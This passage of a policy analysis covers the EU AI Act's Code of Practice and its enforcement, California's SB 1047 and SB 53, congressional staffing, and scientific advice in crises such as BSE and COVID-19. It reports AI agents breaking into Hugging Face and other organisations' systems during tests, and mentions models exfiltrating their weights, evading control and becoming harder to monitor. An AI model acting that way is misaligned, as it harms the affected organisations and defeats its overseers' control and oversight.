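The first draft listed six kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, only four were still compulsory. The experts had dropped automated AI research as a separate category and moved large-scale discrimination to a list of risks that companies might consider.

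The drafts do not show which participants prompted each change, so it is hard to establish who persuaded the chairs, but a shorter list suited the companies. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that protecting fundamental rights had become optional. The final text gave them part of what they wanted by requiring companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but only the same four categories are compulsory for every model the chapter covers.

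Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most advanced models but does not require an outside evaluator, and the Act's preamble accepts internal or external testing. The chairs' third draft went further, requiring companies to obtain an independent assessment of systemic risks before release unless they qualified for an exception. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, called these assessments burdensome.

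The chairs kept the requirement but narrowed it to evaluations of the model itself. A company can forgo outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could apply often, since few organisations can test frontier models well. Its scope also depends on who counts as qualified, which the AI Office took up only later. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, the office asked experts what independence and qualifications evaluators should have.

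The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which the chairs replaced with specific deadlines. A company must send a first report within two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company's control), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

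Three of the four deadlines match those that the Act sets elsewhere for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Deadlines borrowed from the same law were easier to defend than ones the chairs invented themselves. But the time is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly can meet the deadline and still report long after the incident.

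Much of the chapter would have existed without these 13 people, because the Act already required evaluation, risk reduction and reporting, and the AI Office could have hired consultants to fill in the details. External evaluation is the part the chairs are most likely to have added. It stayed in despite industry complaints, even though the chapter had to be close enough to the Act for member states to accept it.

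### Privileged access, or overreach?

Civil society groups complained mainly about the process. Companies that made general-purpose models joined the plenary like everyone else, but also had their own workshops with the chairs in every drafting round. The first was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued that this gave the largest technology companies an unfair advantage.

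In its report on the first workshop, the European Commission justified consulting model providers separately on the grounds that they are the main addressees of the Code under Article 56. The AI Office had promised to make minutes available to the other participants. Consulting the companies separately was reasonable, because they know things about testing their models that nobody else does. But reading minutes does not give a consumer group the chance to answer an engineer who claims that a test is impossible, and the chairs, working part-time against a deadline, would have struggled to check every such claim themselves.

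Companies objected to the Code's content. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that it created legal uncertainties and that its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The US government had also written to the Commission in April to oppose the Code. In early July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act.

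In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, the chairs responsible for the safety chapter replied that the Code was a voluntary tool that specifies "a way of complying" with some of the Act's duties. The Commission and the AI Board supported them by confirming that the Code was adequate.

Kaplan's objection about external evaluation was reasonable, since the legislators had left it optional. The reply that companies could comply in another way was also fair in July 2025, but whether it remained so would depend on the AI Office accepting the alternatives. UGGC Avocats reported that the Commission had already announced stricter controls for companies that did not sign the code.

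### Who signed

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the Code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. Mistral signed shortly after asking for the pause.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Elon Musk's xAI, which had described the copyright provisions as overreach, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The best-known Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have not signed either.

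Companies may have signed for different reasons. The leading American developers already published safety frameworks and used outside testers, so signing the safety chapter committed some of them to do more of what they already did. Several smaller signatories make no models advanced enough for the chapter to apply. The signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are therefore more informative than the total of 21, because without those companies the safety chapter would have covered little of frontier AI development.

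Signing also gives companies some continuing influence, because the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code consistently. The 13 experts were appointed only to draft the Code, so companies and officials now settle many of the questions it left open.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. The AI Office used the time to collect information from the companies and hold what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" about how they assessed and reduced risks. The 2026 amendment that delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

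The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. British and American testers work under voluntary agreements that give them no comparable powers. For models that were on the market before August 2025, enforcement does not begin until 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

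The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright. Some of the companies were Chinese. The office also enclosed guidance on carrying out an external evaluation.

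The AI Office seems to judge companies against the Code even if they never signed it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, inferred from the office's first requests for information that it expects a company either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If he is right, the Code is less voluntary than it sounds, because non-signers could choose their own evidence but would still have to meet the standards the experts wrote.

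Virkkunen went further in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), where she described testing of very capable models by external experts as an obligation of the AI Act. The legislators had not written that requirement into Article 55. The drafters added it in the safety chapter, so she was presenting their addition as law.

The European Commission has also begun to interpret the Code's wording much as lawyers interpret a statute. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the ordinary meaning, context and purpose of the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It ends with a checklist for assigning four jobs: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance that the system works.

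The AI Office faced its first difficult case in summer 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered other organisations' systems. Both companies had signed the Code, and Virkkunen confirmed that both had sent the Commission incident reports. But she told ECO that the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

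On 9 October she convened the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, whose members include Bengio, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

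The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this covers the incidents. A Commission official told Euronews (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. The official's reading fits the purpose of the law, but it is hard to reconcile with an exemption that depends on whether the company has released the model, and a court may eventually have to decide.

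Critics consider the response too weak. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, and the AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people. In November, three non-profits, two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

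The office can now call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be its best source on incidents that companies have not noticed or not reported. As of October, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a sanction in the case, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

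## Technical advisers and staff in legislatures

The experts in Brussels worked from an existing law, but in the United States, federal duties for developers would have to start with legislators and the aides who draft their bills. Some states have moved faster, and California's public records show in unusual detail how outside experts and committee staff shaped a law on frontier AI.

### What an aide does

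Most congressional aides work in the personal office of one senator or representative. 80,000 Hours calls their portfolios "mile-wide", meaning that the person who handles AI might also cover broadband and energy.

Much of an aide's job is briefing the member. Before a meeting or vote, the aide writes a page or two on what a proposal would do, who supports it and whether the technical claims behind it are right. Before a hearing, the aide drafts the member's questions. A generalist might ask a company whether its model is safe, which invites a reassuring answer. An aide who has trained models could ask how many times testers tried to bypass the safeguards, and whether they tested the version that customers now use. Members can also send written questions after the hearing, and staff can use the answers when they draft a bill.

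For a bill, the aide tells non-partisan lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel what the member wants, and they turn it into statutory language. The aide then checks that the text still does what the member intended, because a definition of "model", for example, might leave out the surrounding software that lets the model act as an agent. Next, the aide negotiates the text with other offices to win a co-sponsor from the other party or the support of a committee chair. Stand-alone bills rarely pass, so staff usually try to attach a provision to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation, and they may have to drop the penalties to get it in.

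Lobbyists bring data, objections and ready-made amendments, which can all be useful to an overstretched office. If a company's lobbyist claims that a test would take six months, a technically trained aide can ask for the evidence or check with a competitor. An office without such an aide may end up choosing between two lobbyists' accounts.

Committee staff usually have more influence over a bill's final wording than staff in personal offices, because committees amend bills and decide which ones move forward. 80,000 Hours ranks committee jobs above those in personal offices, the Senate above the House, and the majority party above the minority.

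### Few staff and no technology office

The House allows each member at most 18 permanent staff, and many of them handle constituents, the press or scheduling. From 1972 Congress had its own research agency for science and technology, the Office of Technology Assessment. Committees requested studies, and a permanent staff of about 140 carried them out with panels of outside specialists. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw the work, and the office set out options without recommending one.

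In 1995, a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment and cut House committee staff by about a third. Critics had complained that the office's studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could bring the office back by funding it again.

Other bodies have taken over part of the work. The Congressional Research Service writes summaries and answers members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office has had a technology assessment team since 2019. But their analysts are not usually present when aides negotiate wording late at night, so a technically trained aide may be the only person there who can see that a definition will not work.

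Britain still has an equivalent, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which has written short briefings for members of both Houses since 1989. Outside experts review the drafts. The office also takes doctoral students on fellowships of about three months. Its work is available to every member and does not depend on one politician keeping a seat. But government lawyers draft most British bills, so parliamentary advisers have less chance to write law than congressional aides do.

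### Access without security

An agency official's draft has to get past supervisors, lawyers and often the White House before outsiders see it. A congressional aide may need approval only from the chief of staff and the member. According to 80,000 Hours, a strong performer in Congress can also go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years.

An aide's influence depends on one politician, who may lose an election, change committees or lose interest in AI. Bills that have not passed expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and a fellow's placement may end sooner. Even an excellent draft will probably fail, although another office can reuse the text later.

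It is hard to show that a particular aide shaped an AI provision, partly because the member takes the credit. The fellow from OpenAI in Senator Blumenthal's office, for example, had an opportunity to influence the senator's licensing proposal, but Politico did not show that the fellow did.

### A legislator with a degree in AI

Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI and chairs the House's AI task force (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unlike a staff adviser, he can propose legislation without first persuading a boss. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which covered research funding, cybersecurity, teacher training and safety rules for the largest models.

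The draft could have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, so its authors split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules went to another committee as the FRONTIER Act. By mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

Obernolte's expertise has probably helped him win trust across party lines. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told the same conference that Congress needed to "get Jay's legislation done". But the majority's leaders control the House floor, and Obernolte's technical knowledge gives him no say over the timetable.

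Expertise also doesn't settle political questions, such as whether states should be allowed to regulate AI development. Obernolte's draft would stop states from regulating how developers build AI models. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said that frontier safety rules in California, New York and Illinois would become a federal matter. Many of the experts who worked on California's rules would presumably object to that change.

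### The veto of SB 1047

California's first attempt at such rules was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut a model down before training it. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to hire independent auditors. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the rules.

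Penalties for causing harm could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For a model just above the cost threshold, the maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and said any rules had to be based on evidence.

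### The working group

Newsom asked for advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and finished the report in June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, and Anka Reuel, a member of the writing group, were also vice-chairs for the EU Code of Practice. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who both worked on the Code, reviewed the draft.

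The group took no position on any bill. It described its approach as "trust but verify", meaning that governments should use companies' knowledge of their own models but have ways to check their claims. It compared AI with tobacco, where companies had suppressed research on the harm their products did. Some respondents thought the comparison unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports. The group said it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

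Bommasani and colleagues based their evidence of secrecy on an index that scored major developers on how much they disclosed. On average, developers scored 31% for disclosing their measures to reduce risk and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models once in use. Bommasani had led the work on that index, and several members of the group had already recommended incident reporting to the federal government. The experts therefore had proposals ready when Newsom asked for them, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

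The group also found that evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one study, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them.

### The recommendations and the law

Wiener had started again with a narrower bill, SB 53, which mainly covered whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers. The state Senate passed it 37–0 before the working group finished. Wiener and the Assembly committee then added rules on transparency and incidents. The table compares the group's advice with the law.

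| Subject | Working group's advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Disclose risks, the measures against them and how the two relate | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model |
| Data and use | Disclose how developers get training data and where people use the models | Neither; a separate California law covers training data |
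| Outside evaluation | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for the researchers who do it | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators; no compulsory audit and no protection for researchers |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Covers dangers that break no law, but only for employees who work on safety risks |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with narrow criteria at first | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; the public may also report |
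| Use inside companies | Oversee models during internal testing and use as well as after release | Large developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Who is covered | Avoid general tests of company size; don't rely on compute alone; let the measures change | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue; only the legislature can change the definitions |

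The law follows the advice most closely on incident reporting and least closely on outside evaluation. It also follows the advice closely in its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The working group had told policymakers to focus on the risk that a model adds to what existing technology already allows, so the law leaves out dangers from information that people can easily find elsewhere.

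The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations used the report to argue against the bill. They quoted its warning about company-size thresholds and pointed out that a small company could build a dangerous model. Their objection was reasonable, although the working group also accepted that an exemption based on revenue might suit a law meant to protect start-ups.

### What committee staff added and lost

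The audit clause is the best evidence of what legislative staff contributed, though who proposed it is unclear. In summer 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to require annual independent audits, and its analysis described them as a way to carry out the working group's advice. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. These details look like the work of staff who had read the working group's report closely, but the analysis does not identify who proposed the clause. SB 1047 had also required audits, so the idea could have come from Wiener's office or from the advocacy groups that sponsored the bill.

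Amendments in early September removed the clause to meet opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and ended the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. John Bennett, the committee aide who prepared the September analysis, listed these changes and compared the bill with the working group's recommendations. Even when aides cannot stop a concession, they can make sure members know about it before they vote.

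The Senate approved the final version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The working group seems to have mattered more for the politics than for the ideas. New York's legislature passed a bill with similar safety plans and incident reports in June 2025, and leading developers already published much of what California would require. Newsom had objected to SB 1047's focus on the largest models, but SB 53 has the same focus and uses the same compute threshold. The new bill was much less demanding, with no power to block a release and far smaller penalties. The report gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign a frontier AI law a year after rejecting one, and gave Wiener a list of measures that the governor's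 advisers had endorsed.

The law still turns voluntary promises into duties. Anthropic supported it partly because rivals might otherwise cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. But a large developer can weaken its own framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

The September amendments also narrowed the definition of an incident. The theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents caused no known injuries when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived it in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

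SB 53 did not create the specialist board that SB 1047 had proposed. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Several commenters on the working group's draft doubted that California had enough AI expertise to regulate the industry, but the group considered this outside its task. The office must review every report developers send, so it will need someone who can tell a model evading control from an ordinary software fault.

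## Scientific advice to governments in crises

An official who hears that an AI model has evaded its controls will probably need a scientist to explain what happened, and may have only days to act. Governments have faced similar problems with food scares, illegal drugs and epidemics, and inquiries have documented some of the British cases in great detail.

### One question, four kinds of adviser

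*The Honest Broker* (2007), by the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., distinguishes four roles that a scientist can play in policy. A minister might ask a scientist whether to press a company to delay a new AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

- A pure scientist publishes research on the subject and leaves the minister to find it.
- A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as whether the model helped volunteers in a trial, and gives no opinion on a delay.
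- An issue advocate argues for one course, for example a three-month delay.
- An honest broker sets out the options (full release, release to vetted customers, a delay), explains the likely results of each and leaves the choice to the minister.

Pielke considers all four roles legitimate. He objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which a scientist presents a preferred policy as though the evidence required it. An arbiter is most useful when people agree on the goal and the facts are fairly certain. Otherwise, Pielke prefers an honest broker, which is usually a committee because one person rarely knows enough to cover every option fairly.

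Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, had already questioned whether anyone could separate the facts so neatly. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the committees that advised American environmental and drug regulators, she argued that regulatory science, which supports official decisions, differs from ordinary research. Scientists produce it to a deadline from incomplete evidence, some of it from companies with money at stake. Advisers must therefore judge which studies count and how much proof is enough. Even which of these judgements to call "science" and which to call "policy" is partly negotiated.

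The minister's question is an example of what she meant. Suppose 40 volunteers attempt a laboratory task with the model's help and 40 without it, and 16 of the first group succeed against 10 of the second. The success rate rises from 25% to 40%, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +35 percentage points. An arbiter could truthfully report either that there was no statistically significant effect or that the model might more than double the success rate. The choice depends on whether the adviser is more afraid of a false alarm or a missed danger. An honest broker would give both summaries, but would still have to decide which options were realistic enough to list.

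### BSE: reassurance in place of uncertainty

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. A working party led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood reported in 1989 that the risk to people was remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this estimate was wrong. For years ministers and officials repeated the estimate and largely left out the warning. In May 1990, soon after vets found a similar disease in a cat, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

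*The BSE Inquiry* (Phillips, Bridgeman and Ferguson-Smith, 2000) concluded that the government had not lied about the risk to humans, because ministers believed it was remote. They also feared that the public would overreact to talk of danger. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, and found that people felt betrayed when the government announced that BSE had probably been transmitted to humans.

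The reassurance also weakened the precautions. In 1989 the government had banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other offal from human food, which was more than the working party had recommended. But the people carrying out the ban in slaughterhouses did not know how important it might be, and some were careless. The inquiry recommended that governments admit uncertainty openly and that advisory committees publish their advice and the reasons for it.

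### David Nutt: an adviser who disagreed in public

David Nutt, a psychiatrist and pharmacologist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. British ministers must by law consult the council before they change a drug's classification, but they don't have to follow its advice. In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in the lowest of the three legal classes, and the government moved it up a class anyway.

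In October 2009 a research centre published Nutt's lecture *Estimating Drug Harms*, in which he criticised that decision and ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy. The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him within days, arguing that he could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Several members of the council resigned in protest.

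In Pielke's terms, Johnson saw Nutt as an issue advocate, while Nutt saw himself as an arbiter reporting the evidence. Both views were defensible. Nutt's ranking drew on published research, but an earlier version weighted physical harm, dependence and harm to society equally, a choice that no experiment can show is correct. Because Nutt was an unpaid outside expert, the impartiality rules that bind civil servants did not determine what he could say.

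The government published its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* in March 2010. Under these principles, independent advisers may speak publicly about their work even when it conflicts with policy, if they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Ministers should explain publicly why they have rejected advice, and advisers should accept that ministers also weigh other factors. Neither side should undermine mutual trust, but this rule is vague enough that a minister could still use it against an adviser like Nutt.

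### COVID-19: SAGE advised and ministers decided

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no permanent members, so its chairs invite experts to suit the emergency. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, first convened it for COVID-19 on 22 January 2020 and chaired it with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. Its remit was to give decision-makers across the UK a single source of scientific advice, not to make policy.

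*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second report by UK Covid-19 Inquiry chair Baroness Hallett, covers political decisions and concludes that SAGE worked well and needs no fundamental change. But the government had designed SAGE for short emergencies, and SAGE met 105 times in about two years. A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argued that nobody had presented a convincing alternative and that many critics had misunderstood SAGE's role.

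The expertise was narrow. Vallance admitted a tendency to invite scientists whom the organisers already knew. Leon Danon, a member of SAGE's modelling group, said that modellers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the group and that this made its advice less robust. Many scientists were unpaid, so the work, like that on the EU's code, favoured people who could get time away from their jobs. Whitty replied that including every possible representative would make the group impossibly large and leave less time to debate the science. Hallett recommended a register of willing experts, similar to the lists proposed for emergency AI hiring in the United States, with open calls to refresh it. According to the UK Government (2026), officials already keep such a register and will consider open calls, though they worry about the number of applicants.

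The largest gap was in economics. Neither SAGE nor any equivalent group considered the economic effects of infections or restrictions. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said the Treasury could not meaningfully model the overall cost of a lockdown, partly because nobody knew what would happen to the economy without one. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, therefore had extensive modelling of infections but very little of the economic cost of controlling them.

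SAGE's separation from politics also affected which options its scientists examined. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said that his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was not clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. The government had not explained its aims, so the scientists guessed at the limits of policy and spent less time on lockdowns, which the government adopted soon afterwards. They also rarely heard back about their advice. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural science group, said that its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

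#### Consensus and "following the science"

SAGE gave its written advice as minutes that stated a consensus. Officials had adopted this method after a review of the 2009 swine flu response recommended giving ministers a unified statement. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, said that reaching consensus added at most two days. But the minutes left out minority views. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist, warned that a single view gives ministers too few options and steers them towards one policy.

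Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, defended the practice. He said that a prime minister given a range of opinions would ask the two senior advisers which one to believe, and would end up relying on one person's view. Hallett largely agreed, but wanted future minutes to state how confident the group was and what caused any uncertainty. She also recommended giving ministers a range of options, which would move SAGE from the role Pielke calls arbiter towards the one he calls honest broker.

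Ministers sometimes misread even careful advice. Vallance wrote in his notes that Johnson "just couldn't get" the idea of doubling times. In autumn 2020 modellers prepared scenarios of how bad the epidemic could become if the government did nothing more. Ministers cited them publicly to justify a second lockdown, and critics later treated the scenarios as failed predictions and attacked the modellers.

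In spring 2020 ministers used some form of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of 30 press conferences. Hallett criticised the phrase because it hid ministers' responsibility and suggested that scientists had dictated the policy, which may have contributed to the abuse of some scientists. It also implied that scientific advice was unanimous and unchanging. The scientists had made mistakes. According to the BBC, Vallance told the inquiry they had been "wrong" to think that they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave. Hallett preferred "informed by the science", but admitted that it also leaves out everything else ministers must weigh.

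The government did not publish SAGE's minutes until 29 May 2020, so before then the public could not check what science ministers were following. Hallett recommended publishing scientific, economic and social advice early in future, with limited exceptions. The UK Government agreed that transparency was important, but said it might withhold advice if sharing it could cause "unintended or harmful outcomes". That is uncomfortably close to the reasoning behind the reassurance over BSE.

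#### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Ministers introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which modelling shows would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The inquiry also thought that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

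The inquiry based its figure of 23,000 fewer deaths on work by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. Using a model of the epidemic, the team estimated that deaths would have been 48% lower if the measures had begun a week sooner. The inquiry then subtracted the estimated deaths from the actual number. A week makes a large difference in such a model because infections were doubling every few days.

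In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, the Office for Statistics Regulation criticised the executive summary for stating that modelling "has established" the reduction, because this hid the model's uncertainty. It also confirmed with Ferguson that his scenario moved both the voluntary restrictions and the lockdown forward by a week, so the 23,000 figure probably overstates what an earlier lockdown alone would have achieved. The regulator did not dispute the inquiry's conclusion about timing.

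The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted that "established" was too definite. He added that the main report used more cautious wording and that the conclusion rested on all the evidence (*Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*). He also pointed out that the academic paper behind Ferguson's evidence had not made clear that the voluntary measures moved too.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further, arguing that the inquiry had treated speculative modelling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The statistician Simon Wood had estimated in 2021 that infections were probably already falling before the lockdown began. If he was right, a model that credits the lockdown with most of the fall would exaggerate the benefit of an earlier one. The 23,000 estimate counts deaths only up to 1 July 2020, so it does not subtract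 any that an earlier lockdown would only have postponed past that date.

A separate objection concerns value for money. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) argues that Britain's COVID measures, taken as a whole, cost far more per year of life saved than the £30,000 the health service usually accepts for a new drug. A shorter lockdown that started earlier might have cost less, but the Treasury had no model it could have used to tell ministers so.

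### Three bodies that advise on AI

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, came out of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members the following February, over American objections.

The American advisory body is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which President Trump re-established by executive order to recommend ways of strengthening American leadership in science and technology (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026). In October 2026 his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, decided to commission a report from the council on risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability"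 (NDTV, *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*). The task force is also writing its own report, due within 120 days (Hindustan Times, *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*).

| Body | Who appoints | What it may recommend | How it reports disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The British government chose the chair; participating countries and organisations nominate an advisory panel; independent experts write the text | No particular policy; it summarises evidence on capabilities, risks and ways to reduce them | The text describes where experts differ and where evidence is weak |
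| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from a list proposed by the secretary-general | No particular policy; its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it | The founding resolution appears to leave this to the members |
| US science council | The president | Any policy it chooses to advise | The White House has apparently announced no procedure |

The first two bodies resemble Pielke's arbiter, though they also do some of the honest broker's work when they compare ways to reduce risk. They are independent partly because many governments are involved and no single one can dismiss everybody. But no minister is obliged to reply to them.

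The American council has a more direct route to a decision-maker and is much closer to the industry. Its first members included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to The Insider's *Трамп назначил своих советников по ИИ, среди них Цукерберг, Брин и Хуанг*. All three companies signed Trump's voluntary safety accord. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. One of the council's co-chairs, the venture capitalist David Sacks, is also an outside participant in the task force that asked for the report. Council members know the technology and the business well, but several would be assessing risks from their own companies' products.

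### Where the comparison with a pandemic fails

SAGE could draw on state bodies, namely the Office for National Statistics and the public health agencies, but companies hold much of the best evidence on frontier AI, including records of failed safety tests and internal incidents. According to ABC News, the Trump administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies carry out the September accord.

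Government testing and the EU AI Office's powers fill part of the gap. The American task force also plans a system for companies to notify the government of breaches and other problems, according to NDTV.

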